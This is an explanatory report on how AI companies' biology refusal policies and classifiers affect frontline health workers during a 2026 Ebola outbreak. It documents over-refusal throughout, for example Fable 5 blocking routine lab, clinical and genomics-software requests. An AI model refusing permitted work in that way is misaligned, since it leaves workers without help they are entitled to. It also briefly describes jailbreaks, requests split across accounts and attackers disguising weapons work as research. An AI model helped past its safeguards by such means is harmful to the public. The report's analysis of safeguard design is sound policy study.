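# Frontline health workers, pathogen information and AI refusal policies

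## What are dual-use refusal policies, and why do health workers meet them?

A dual-use refusal policy is an AI company's rule that its models should not answer certain questions because the answers, though useful to medicine or science, could also help someone do harm. In biology the rules mostly concern dangerous pathogens and toxins. The companies wrote them with biological weapons in mind, but doctors, laboratory staff and outbreak teams also ask about dangerous pathogens, usually because they may have encountered one at work.

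A laboratory technician in a district hospital might receive blood from a feverish, bleeding patient whose doctors suspect a viral haemorrhagic fever (the group of illnesses that includes Ebola and Lassa fever). The technician asks an AI model what precautions to take and how to make the sample safe to test. The question is routine for a technician, and urgent with a patient this ill. But someone who had obtained infected material and wanted to work with it without catching the disease could ask the same thing, quite possibly in the same words.

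The technician wants dual-use information, which is knowledge that serves medicine or science but could also help someone cause harm. Much ordinary biology is dual-use. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists cannot produce without growing the pathogen they are trying to prevent. It also gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. It is hard to see how anyone could teach the useful parts of this knowledge without the hazardous ones.

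For the technician, a refusal is any outcome in which they do not get the substance of what they asked for. The model itself may decline, or a separate filter may block the request. Sometimes the company passes a blocked request to a less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback. This counts as a refusal only if the weaker model's reply does not give the technician what the job requires.

Refusal policies can lead to two kinds of error. A false refusal (also called over-refusal) is when a legitimate request that was safe to answer is refused. A missed harmful request is when someone gets an answer they should not have had. Unless a company improves its filter, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. A better filter can reduce both.

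How much a missed request matters depends on uplift, the added ability a person gains from an AI model compared with their other sources. The model gives a would-be attacker little uplift if the answer is in a manual anyone can download. The same answer adds little for a technician who can phone a reference laboratory, but it may help a lot in a low-resource setting, meaning a place short of specialists, laboratory capacity, money or reliable internet access.

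### Why the safeguards are strict

Companies start from tests of what a model can do, not from who is asking, when they decide how strict to be. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from an industry body for the large AI developers, describes the common arrangement. Each member firm has published a safety framework that commits it to extra safeguards once its tests suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that could enable extreme harm if the firm released the model without those safeguards.

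Two decisions in 2025 put this plan into effect in ways that users could notice. In its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the safety report published with the models, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of weapons uplift that its framework tied to "AI Safety Level 3", or ASL-3. It therefore released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, which cover what the model will do for users and how the company guards the model's files against theft. The consultancy IntuitionLabs dates this to May. In July, OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and run code, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its test for High, but switched on the safeguards as a precaution.

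So neither company had shown that its model could help someone make a weapon, but each added safeguards because it could not rule that out. This is a defensible way to treat a catastrophic risk, but it means that safeguards are introduced before the danger is established and apply to a wide range of topics. People who ask ordinary questions about those topics are the first to be affected.

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic judges its models against two chemical and biological (CB) thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon, as Anthropic put it in September 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a set of outside notes on the company's policy, adds that the person might hold an undergraduate science degree, the help must be significant, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.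 A model reaches the higher threshold, CB-2, by functionally replacing the rare expert talent that Anthropic believes limits the development of novel weapons. According to *Section 2* of the same notes, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk.

In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic launched the public version, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected many false refusals, but the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the filter. In August it narrowed the filter and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

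Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as CB-1, not CB-2. The model has the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This is a bigger change for ordinary users than it sounds, because Fable's blocked biology questions went to the previous Opus model, Opus 5, which did not have these safeguards.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that the model fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that quotes the system card at length, reports part of the evidence. Teams used the model to work on demanding scientific scenarios, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,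 and Anthropic found that the model still overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but doubted that tests like these would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the same decision for Mythos 5.1 and noted how heavily that decision depended on evaluations that take a lot of human labour.

OpenAI also places its models in a strict risk category, including ones it does not sell as its most powerful. It treated all three models in its GPT-5.6 family as High in biology and chemistry. Its two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the everyday model GPT-6.2 Sol, also meet the High threshold, according to passages from the company's assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists a separate set of biology tests for "Critical", a level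 above High. Mowshowitz doubted, without much confidence, that the models belonged at Critical.

The ability that worries the companies is close to the one the technician wants. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tests models for their makers, gave hard virology questions drawn from research and laboratory work to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its biology filters (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model scored about 61%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. A high test score doesn't establish that a model can give safe advice at a particular bench. The figure also excludes questions the model refused, so it measures what the model knows rather than what a user can get from it. Still, such a model would be useful to someone with no virologist to call.

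### Who is asking, and by which route

In this report, a frontline health worker is a clinician, community health worker, laboratory technician or outbreak responder who deals directly with patients, samples or cases. The term excludes research virologists who design vaccines at an institute. The two groups may ask some of the same questions, but a researcher usually has an institution with a biosafety office and a name that a company can look up, while a community health worker may have only a phone.

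Some of these workers reach an AI model through a consumer app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Others use a chat service that a charity, health ministry or private firm runs inside a messaging app, or a clinic's decision-support tool, which suggests diagnoses or next steps and may use a language model. A few, mostly in better-equipped laboratories, use a programming interface (API), which lets software send requests directly to the model. The chat services and decision-support tools will often depend on an API too, but the API account belongs to whoever built the service.

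How a health worker gets access to a model matters because much of the protection sits outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes model-level safeguards, which are trained into the model, from system-level safeguards, which monitor or filter its inputs and outputs. Model-level safeguards apply wherever the model is used, but system-level safeguards belong to a particular product or account, and a company can set them differently for different customers.

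Anthropic offers a form of verified access, meaning looser safeguards for users or organisations whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The comparison table on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page suggests that the safeguards have little effect on scientific work in general but a large effect in a few parts of biology. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. For protein design, the table has a score only for Mythos, and Anthropic explains that it shows Mythos results where Fable's safeguards intervene.

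Under the August rules, Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks when a technician using the Claude app asked about interpreting laboratory results or understanding symptoms, but it still sent virology requests that it considered dual-use to the weaker model. A question about a suspected haemorrhagic fever sample can involve both. Anthropic's help page explains that if the filter fires, the app stays on an Opus model for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and that switching back may trigger the same safeguard again while the original request is still in the conversation. A technician who keeps one conversation open through a night shift could spend most of the shift with the weaker model because of a single message.

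Health workers may also use a model through a product that another company has built on an API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and the API as ways to use the new models. Developers who use the API write their own standing instructions for the model and may add their own filters. The security firm NeuralTrust, summarising Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, notes that safety results were consistently better in the Claude app, which has Anthropic's standing instructions, than through the API without them, and that Anthropic advises developers to add comparable safeguards themselves. Not all developers will do so. A nurse using a clinic's tool may therefore get the model maker's safeguards, those plus the developer's, or a model the developer chose because it was cheap, and may have no way to find out which.

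Developers of open-weight models cannot enforce safeguards, because anyone can download the model files and run them. These models can work without an internet connection, which makes them attractive for remote clinics. Whoever runs one decides whether it has a filter, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that refusal training may be less reliable in such models because further training can undo it.

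A model's answers can change over time even when a worker reaches it by the same route. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of a test that mixes hazardous biology questions with harmless ones, including some deliberately close to the boundary. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. SecureBio traced the change to the system-level blocks. A worker who gave up on the model in October would have had no way of knowing that it was worth trying again in November.

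Whichever service a health worker uses, the model receives only text, sometimes with an image or a file. It cannot verify where the user works, who they are or why they are asking. A technician can explain that they work in a hospital laboratory and are testing a patient's sample, but anyone can type the same explanation. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know this and make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so a convincing professional explanation is least useful as evidence for the requests the company most wants to stop. A company may also know something about the account. In the consumer app, that is often little more than an email address and a payment card. When a technician uses a charity's chat service, the account identifies the charity but not the technician.

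## What pathogen information do frontline health workers need, and how much of it is sensitive?

The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in spring 2026 illustrates what health workers need to know about a dangerous pathogen, and how soon. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, one of several filoviruses that produce Ebola disease. Marburg virus belongs to the same family. By 2 December the DRC had reported 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). This virus has no licensed vaccine or specific treatment, so the response depends on finding patients early and caring for them without spreading the infection.

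### From the first patient to a diagnosis

The first known patient was a health worker who fell ill in late April. On 5 May WHO received an alert about an unknown illness in a mining area of Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days. The national laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed Ebola on 15 May. WHO's first report on the outbreak (2026) describes a "four-week detection gap", although the dates it gives are less than three weeks apart. It suggests that clinicians were slow to suspect Ebola, partly because other viral fevers were going round.

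Bundibugyo disease is easy to mistake for malaria because both start with fever, tiredness, muscle pain and headache. *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), the first weekly report from WHO's Africa office, describes a 51-year-old woman who was treated for suspected malaria, got worse and travelled to Uganda, where a laboratory confirmed Bundibugyo. While a patient is still in the waiting room, a clinician or community health worker needs the case definition (the symptoms and exposures that make someone a suspected case) and news of what is circulating nearby. Health authorities write the case definition, and WHO publishes the news. WHO's report of 8 June 2026 lists a daily update, a situation report every Tuesday and outbreak news every Thursday.

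Before anyone touches the patient, staff need to know where to isolate them and what protective equipment to wear. They also need to know what to do about a colleague who has already had unprotected contact. WHO took the four deaths as a sign of critical breaches in infection control, and by 6 June the DRC had confirmed infections in 16 health and care workers. WHO publishes an infection-control guideline for Ebola and Marburg disease, with separate guidance on workers who may have been exposed. WHO also tells any country that newly detects a suspected case to isolate the patient, start care, seek a definite diagnosis and begin tracing contacts within the first 24 hours.

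Someone then has to take a sample, usually the same day. They need to know which kind to take, how to protect themselves and how to get the sample safely to a laboratory. *Laboratory guidance and resources for Ebola disease*, from the EU's disease-control agency, ECDC, recommends blood or plasma from living patients and an oral swab from the dead, and says that only trained staff should take samples. WHO's *Diagnostic testing for Ebola and Marburg virus diseases* (2024) says that a negative result from blood drawn in the first 72 hours of illness does not rule out infection, so the patient needs a second test. The 30-page July 2026 update, *The Diagnostic testing for Ebola disease and Marburg virus disease*, covers everything from collecting the specimen to reporting the result.

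The first laboratory tests in this outbreak missed the virus. The provincial laboratory in Bunia ran 20 samples on the standard Ebola test, a cartridge for the widely installed GeneXpert machine, and all came back negative. Staff sent samples to the national institute, INRB, which found an Ebola-type virus in eight of them by PCR, a method that copies genetic material until there is enough to detect. Sequencing, which reads the virus's genetic code, then identified it as Bundibugyo. MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026), a brief from the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, explains that the GeneXpert cartridge detects only the species behind most past Ebola outbreaks. Experts it cites believe this contributed to the delay.

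The Bunia technicians needed to know which viruses their test could detect. Such facts became harder to keep track of as new tests arrived. MSF Access describes three kits for one machine, the RadiOne. One detects Ebola viruses but can't distinguish between species, another can tell Ebola from Marburg, and only the third identifies Bundibugyo. A technician who confuses the kits could report a result that the kit can't establish.

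Laboratories also had to use tests before anyone had finished checking them. INRB and Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency, compared RadiOne's results with those of standard laboratory PCR while clinicians were already relying on RadiOne to manage patients. WHO assesses new tests through an emergency listing procedure, which has a page for Bundibugyo tests (2026). WHO made and announced the first listing on 2 July, nearly seven weeks after INRB confirmed the outbreak. It later listed a new GeneXpert panel that does detect Bundibugyo but does not distinguish it from other Ebola viruses. The panel takes about an hour, according to LabMedica's *WHO Emergency Listing Supports Rapid Molecular Testing for Ebola Outbreak Response*.

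Before testing a sample, technicians often need to inactivate it, which means treating it so that the virus can no longer infect anyone. Any procedure that involves live Ebola virus belongs in a BSL-4 laboratory, the highest biosafety level, and MSF Access counts only three of these in Africa (in Côte d'Ivoire, Gabon and South Africa). Other laboratories can do diagnostic work only if they inactivate samples first. Within days of the outbreak's confirmation, PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, released public guidance, *General procedures for inactivation of potentially infectious samples with Ebola virus* (2026), dated 20 May.

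A laboratory should also assess the risk before a sample reaches the bench. ABSA (2026), a professional association for biosafety, has published considerations for laboratories that handle suspected viral haemorrhagic fevers. The assessment it describes starts with the patient's travel and exposure history and whether the symptoms fit. ABSA also refers staff to public guidelines from the United States and Canada and to international standards.

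### Sequencing, treatment, vaccines and burial

Responders use sequencing to identify a virus and to help work out how cases are connected, and it can still be useful when it takes days rather than hours. The first genomes from this outbreak appeared on Virological.org, an open forum for virologists, on 18 May, three days after confirmation. Four days later Africa CDC recommended four tests that developers had designed with sequences from earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks. The tests would probably have taken longer if nobody had shared those sequences. Public health bodies want this information in the open, even though it describes a very dangerous virus. In its December 2024 guidance, WHO strongly encourages countries to put sequence data in public databases. Minutes from ANRS (2026), the French infectious-disease research agency, list faster data sharing as a priority from a July meeting on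 the outbreak.

Treatment starts before the laboratory result and continues hour by hour. WHO's 86-page guideline on the clinical management of filovirus disease (2026) covers monitoring, fluids, shock, suspected bacterial infection, bleeding and the follow-up of survivors. Most of this is ordinary hospital medicine, although staff have to do it in protective equipment. WHO wrote the guideline for clinicians who often work with limited resources, and its news release of 17 June 2026 summarises it as 16 recommendations on supportive care.

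Vaccination is less settled. The only licensed Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, targets a related virus. WHO's *Ebola* page (2026) lists emergency guidance, issued on 31 August, on Ervebo's possible use against Bundibugyo, along with reports from the experts who choose candidate vaccines. The Tumaini trial began testing Ervebo in October. On 30 November it gave the first doses of a vaccine designed specifically for Bundibugyo, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). A vaccinator needs to know on the day who is eligible and which side effects to watch for. The trial's scientists have more time, but they have to answer the harder questions of what immune response a vaccine produces and whether it prevents disease. INRB leads the trial with the University of Antwerp, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase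 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026), so the institute that tests patients' samples is also doing vaccine research.

Burial teams have little time, because a body can infect the people who wash or touch it. WHO advises that trained people conduct burials, with the family present and local customs respected. In past outbreaks of the more common Ebola virus, teams used rapid tests mainly on the dead, so that safe burials could go ahead before laboratory results came back. MSF Access notes that no rapid test exists specifically for Bundibugyo and that older tests are not reliable enough for other Ebola species. WHO's late-September report (2026) describes a persistently high rate of deaths in communities, where the first person to deal with a body may be a relative or a community health worker.

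All of this involves communicating with the public. People need to hear early, in a language they speak, how the virus spreads and why early treatment helps. WHO advises working through local and religious leaders and traditional healers, and in August Africa CDC and WHO (2026) called for a more community-led response. WHO also publishes advice for particular groups, such as displaced people in camps.

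### Where the sensitive questions are

Clinicians need mostly textbook medicine, and burial teams and community health workers need even less technical detail. Laboratory staff ask about biosafety, inactivation and whether a test works, which are closer to the topics AI companies restrict. Responders who do genomics or vaccine work come closest, because they ask how the virus is changing and what the changes do.

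SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological knowledge by risk into three tiers, each with a rule about who should get an answer. Catastrophe Avoidance covers a very small set of topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens or evading companies' checks on synthetic DNA orders. Under the proposal, developers would remove this material from training data, and models would refuse it to everyone except researchers checking that the removal worked. Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) covers research knowledge with notable potential for misuse, which models would give to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them. Related Biology covers everything else, and models would always answer questions about it.

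Fifteen specialists turned the scheme into a test of 542 questions, with 249 in the top tier, 149 in the middle and 144 in the bottom. SecureBio calls ten of the 24 themes in Related Biology "close-to-boundary", meaning that they cover harmless questions about risky subjects. Many of a health worker's questions about Ebola would fall under these themes, where the strictest models' false refusals also cluster.

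This report sorts the outbreak response tasks below by interpreting Marshall and colleagues' theme descriptions. Marshall and colleagues did not sort the tasks themselves, and a biosecurity specialist might place some differently.

| What the worker needs | Who needs it | Nearest BioTIER tier (interpretation) |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, supportive care, types of protective equipment | Clinicians, community health workers | Related Biology |
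| Which viruses a test detects, and how to read a negative result | Laboratory staff, clinicians | Related Biology |
| How to inactivate a sample before testing | Laboratory staff | Unclear, as no theme names it |
| A written risk assessment for the laboratory | Laboratory staff | Biomedical DURC for templates, Related Biology for concepts |
| How much virus a sample contains | Laboratory staff, vaccine researchers | Biomedical DURC |
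| Whether a changed virus could escape a test or a vaccine | Genomics and vaccine teams | Related Biology in principle, close to Catastrophe Avoidance in detail |
| How fast the disease is spreading | Epidemiologists | Related Biology, with some overlap with Catastrophe Avoidance |

Measuring the amount of virus is the clearest case of overlap. BioTIER puts it in the same middle-tier theme as changing a pathogen's genome, and the methods it names include a form of PCR that diagnostic laboratories use routinely. To find the smallest amount of virus a new test can detect, a laboratory needs material containing a known amount. So a technician checking a new Bundibugyo test could need middle-tier information, and so could someone growing a virus who wanted to know how well it was growing.

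Risk assessments are in the middle tier because Marshall and colleagues are concerned that someone could use convincing paperwork to obtain controlled materials. If a company followed the scheme exactly, its model could explain the purpose of a risk assessment to any technician. It could draft one only for a technician whose identity and institution the company had checked, though a small hospital laboratory may need the draft more than the explanation.

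Inactivation is harder to place. The biosafety theme in Related Biology covers frameworks and concepts, but a technician with a blood sample wants practical instructions. A company could reasonably put these instructions in either of the lower two tiers. The bottom tier seems the better fit because the instructions protect the technician by making the sample less dangerous, and official bodies already publish them, although they could also protect someone who should not have the sample.

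The top tier overlaps with outbreak work in a few places. One of its themes includes altering the parts of a genome that tests look for. A genomics team watching an outbreak needs to know whether the virus has already changed in those places by chance, because the test could then miss it. Another theme covers mutations that help a virus escape immunity, which vaccine researchers also have to consider. The reproduction number (how many people each patient infects on average) is in the bottom tier as a standard measure in epidemiology and in the top tier as one of the criteria for judging a pathogen's pandemic potential. The specialists' questions in the top tier require much more than a definition, so most epidemiologists would have no trouble. But a model or filter would have to judge the purpose and level of detail of a request, because the topic alone does not show which tier it belongs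 in.

Frontline health workers do not need some of the most worrying knowledge. A district technician, for example, can do the whole job without knowing how to grow live Ebola virus, which is work for a BSL-4 laboratory. Neither the DRC nor Uganda appears on MSF Access' list of African countries that have one. The overlap between what frontline workers need and what is sensitive is therefore smaller than the word "Ebola" might suggest, and companies could let a model help with testing inactivated samples while still having it refuse to help grow the virus.

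BioTIER also tags questions about "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the United States regulates most tightly, so that a company can keep blocking those questions even for verified researchers. The tagged agents include the Ebola, Marburg and Lassa viruses, and 92 of the 149 middle-tier questions carry a tag. A company that used the tag this way could refuse questions about haemorrhagic fevers even from a verified haemorrhagic fever laboratory. However, the scheme is only a proposal, and companies decide for themselves what to refuse.

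### When the guidance exists but is hard to use

WHO and its partners already publish, for free, most of what clinicians need and much of what technicians need. WHO said in its temporary recommendations of 22 May 2026 that its interim technical guidance is gathered on one web page and will keep changing with the evidence. A worker with a fast connection, an hour to read and good English or French might have little use for an AI model, but many of those responding to this outbreak lack at least one of these.

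WHO's December report lists poor mobile network coverage, insecurity and a shortage of transport among the obstacles to surveillance and response. Teams have been following up 79 to 84% of contacts each week, against a target of 95%. An AI model that runs in a data centre is no help when the network is down, and a guideline saved on a phone would be better. An open-weight model on a local computer could also work, if someone had installed it beforehand and the clinic had electricity.

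Language is another barrier. The menu on WHO's website, including the page for *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026), offers seven languages. These include French, the DRC's official language, but not Swahili or Lingala, which many people in the affected provinces speak. Doctors and technicians generally train in French, but a community health worker who has to explain a safe burial to a grieving family may need the advice in another language. A model can translate it in seconds, although someone who speaks the language should check the result. The model's safeguards may not work the same way in Swahili, and Marshall and colleagues tested only English.

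Paywalls seem to matter less here for official guidance, but they are more of a problem for research. The study of RadiOne's performance that MSF Access cites appeared in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, which restricts many of its articles to subscribers. A laboratory choosing between tests would want to read such studies but may not have a subscription.

Even free guidance can be hard to keep up with. WHO revised its advice on diagnostic testing in July, but MedBox, an online library for aid workers, also carries the December 2024 version, so a technician might first find advice that predates the outbreak. The clinical, infection-control and testing guidance are in separate documents, and a nurse caring for one very sick patient may need a paragraph from each.

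A specialist who would normally answer such questions can ask which machine a laboratory has, notice that it has the wrong kit and suggest what to do instead. But MSF Access describes a shortage of trained laboratory staff and argues that sending more test kits will not fix it. Conflict in Ituri has also made it harder for rapid response teams to reach patients.

An AI model can probably help most here. It can find the relevant passage, put it in the worker's language, apply it to the equipment they have and answer follow-up questions. In early May, a technician in Bunia could have asked whether a negative GeneXpert result ruled out every Ebola virus. The correct answer was no. That information was public, and the question belongs in the tier that models should always answer. It is unclear how much time this would have saved, because the laboratory's samples went to Kinshasa anyway and much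 of the delay came before anyone suspected Ebola.

A model could not have supplied the performance data on the new tests, because nobody had collected it yet. A model can also be as out of date as an old PDF guideline, and this is harder to notice because the guideline has a date on it. If a model's training data on Ebola predates July and it cannot search the web, its answers would not reflect that a GeneXpert panel for Bundibugyo now has a WHO listing. A technician who consulted it in December might get the answer that their GeneXpert machine cannot detect the virus, which was correct in May but is no longer true.

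## How do AI safeguards decide what to refuse?

Suppose the technician from the district hospital asks an AI app how to make a blood sample from a patient with a suspected haemorrhagic fever safe to test. Several separate systems may check the question, and any one of them can stop it. The Frontier Model Forum explains that developers combine safeguards because every safeguard has gaps. They choose ones that should fail in different ways, so that one may catch a request that another misses.

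### The checks on a single request

The first safeguard is training the model to decline certain requests. Developers train it to imitate examples of good behaviour, including refusals. They also have people compare possible answers, and use those preferences as a reward in further training. Some developers get part of this feedback from another AI system that applies written principles. Some also filter the training data to keep the model from learning the most dangerous material, although the Forum warns that this is hard to do without damaging the model's useful knowledge of biology.

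Training like this gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a list of banned questions. This can help the technician, because the model can consider the whole conversation, including the hospital, the patient and the planned test. But people can get around the training with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks, so companies don't rely on it alone.

A safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system, checks incoming questions and the model's answers and blocks those it places in a restricted category. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that questions flagged in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 never reached the main model. The main model might therefore never receive a routine laboratory question, even though it is better able than the classifier to recognise the question as routine.

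If the question passes, the main model either answers or declines. A classifier can then check the answer too. Anthropic describes classifiers that detect both requests for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs. Checking the answer is useful because a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. But the check can also flag an answer to a technician because it includes restricted detail they did not ask for.

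The technician may see different results after a block, depending on the product. Anthropic explained in its system card for Fable 5 that its own apps automatically pass the request to the latest Opus model and notify the user. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a code for the type of refusal, and the developer has to arrange any fallback. If a charity builds a chat service on the API without a fallback, a nurse could get an error message where a user of the Claude app would get an answer from a weaker model.

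Companies may also look at an account's behaviour over time. The Frontier Model Forum's reason is that someone can split a harmful project into requests that look harmless individually, or spread them across accounts. It also acknowledges that suspicious patterns are difficult to define without flagging ordinary research. A technician who spends a night asking about one dangerous virus could plausibly produce such a pattern, especially if they keep rewording a question the filter has blocked.

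This kind of monitoring requires a company to keep conversations. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days' storage of all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers. It said the data would help it detect attacks spread over many requests and find false refusals. A hospital whose staff type in patient details may not be allowed to accept these terms. Anthropic relaxed them in September, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. Eligible customers could use the new model without Anthropic storing their data while the company introduced a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account. Under that system, the customer's staff do any human review by default.

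Combining several checks catches more harmful requests but also stops more harmless ones. In a hypothetical system, three checks each catch 80% of harmful requests and wrongly stop 1% of harmless ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of harmful requests get past all three, but the checks together stop almost 3% of harmless ones. Real mistakes are probably related, since a question that mentions Ebola may trigger every check for the same reason. The checks would then stop fewer harmless requests than this calculation suggests, but they would also miss more harmful ones.

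### How developers build a classifier

Unlike a simple filter that searches for words, the classifiers on the leading models respond to meaning, and their developers have to train them to recognize what to restrict.

Anthropic's researchers described their method, constitutional classifiers, in a January 2025 paper of the same name. They start with a "constitution", written rules for which kinds of content to allow and which to restrict. A language model then uses the rules to generate many example requests and answers of both kinds. It rewrites many of them in other languages and styles, including the styles of known jailbreaks. The researchers train a classifier on these labelled examples to score how likely new text is to contain restricted content. They then choose a threshold, and the system blocks anything that scores above it.

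The researchers tested an early version of the classifiers on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. Without the classifiers, 86% of the attempts succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. On a sample of real traffic to the Claude app, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was negligible for most users. But most people who use the app never ask about pathogens, so an average over all traffic is a poor measure of the effect on virologists or laboratory technicians.

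Generated data make it possible to retrain a classifier quickly when the rules change, but the classifier then depends on what the people writing the rules thought of. If nobody thinks of a district laboratory with the wrong test cartridge, the training data may contain no harmless examples like it, and the classifier will score a technician's question from that laboratory according to the examples it most resembles. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that a classifier may misinterpret its constitution, and that running one slows the model's replies.

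No matter how good the training is, some harmless requests will score higher than some harmful ones. A company that wants to miss very few harmful requests therefore has to set the threshold low enough to block some that are probably harmless. These blocked but probably harmless requests make up the safety margin. Anthropic's diagram places the margin between clearly benign content and dual-use content, with clearly harmful content at the far end. The company blocks requests in the margin "out of an abundance of caution". One reason for the margin is that attackers disguise harmful requests as ordinary research.

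The diagram separates two kinds of refusal that look the same to the person asking. If the technician's question falls in the margin, Anthropic would like to answer it and may do so once the classifier improves. If it falls in the dual-use area, Anthropic means to block it, and a more accurate classifier would block it more reliably. Only a change to the rules, or an exception for that worker, would help a health worker whose legitimate question falls in the dual-use area, even if the answer would be safe to give.

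### Claude Fable 5, June to November 2026

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it kept those classifiers and added new ones. These covered most of biology and chemistry, as well as cybersecurity, attempts to copy the model's abilities and some work on building frontier AI. A question that set off the biology classifier went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

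Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow filter because it was concerned that well-resourced attackers would use its models for very risky biological research, and because the models had become better at practical scientific work. As an example, it described a test of predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to deliver genes. Mythos 5, the same model without the biology block, did this better than specialised protein software, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. The company said the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

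This is evidence for restricting help with virus design, though Anthropic noted that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. Anthropic added in the system card that the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. Neither finding has much to do with a technician who wants to handle a blood sample safely. The filter covered the technician's question because Anthropic did not yet have a classifier precise enough to distinguish that question from the research that worried the company. Anthropic said openly that it had prioritized robustness and coverage over precision.

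At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, even though they blocked almost all biology questions. The figure covers all users, many of whom were writing software or business documents, so someone who only asked about biology could have triggered the safeguards in nearly every session.

The filter also stopped people who had not asked a biology question. Rob Patro, who develops genomics software, maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to plan a rewrite of salmon in another programming language. The system immediately flagged the request on safety grounds and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already moved several of the laboratory's other programs to the new language fairly smoothly, mostly with Opus models. The task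 was software engineering, so the biological vocabulary probably set off the classifier. This is only one person's experience, but it clearly illustrates a filter reacting to the subject of a request rather than its purpose.

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them for a couple of weeks while the two sides negotiated. The complaints resumed when Fable 5 came back. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the over-blocking became a running joke, and some users reported that sessions stopped mid-task. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several outside organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also held back their private test questions because of the 30-day storage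 rule.

Anthropic announced a revised classifier on 7 August. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. They generated new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally blocked harmful content and dual-use research. In Anthropic's own tests across its products, the change cut biology fallbacks by 85%. The company also said that healthcare professionals would get more help with clinical tasks.

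Requests still sent to a weaker model included virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The revision probably removed most of the problem for a doctor treating Ebola. It is hard to tell whether it did the same for the technician, because Anthropic did not define the boundary between clinical work and virology.

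Anthropic also left out much of what an outsider would need to judge the change. The 85% is a relative figure, and the company did not publish the rates behind it, so outsiders cannot work out how many harmless questions the filter still blocks. It also did not publish the constitution or the share of harmful requests that the old and new classifiers miss. Some of this is reasonable to keep private, since detailed rules would help anyone trying to get round them. That reason is much weaker for a false-refusal rate, which would be of little use to an attacker.

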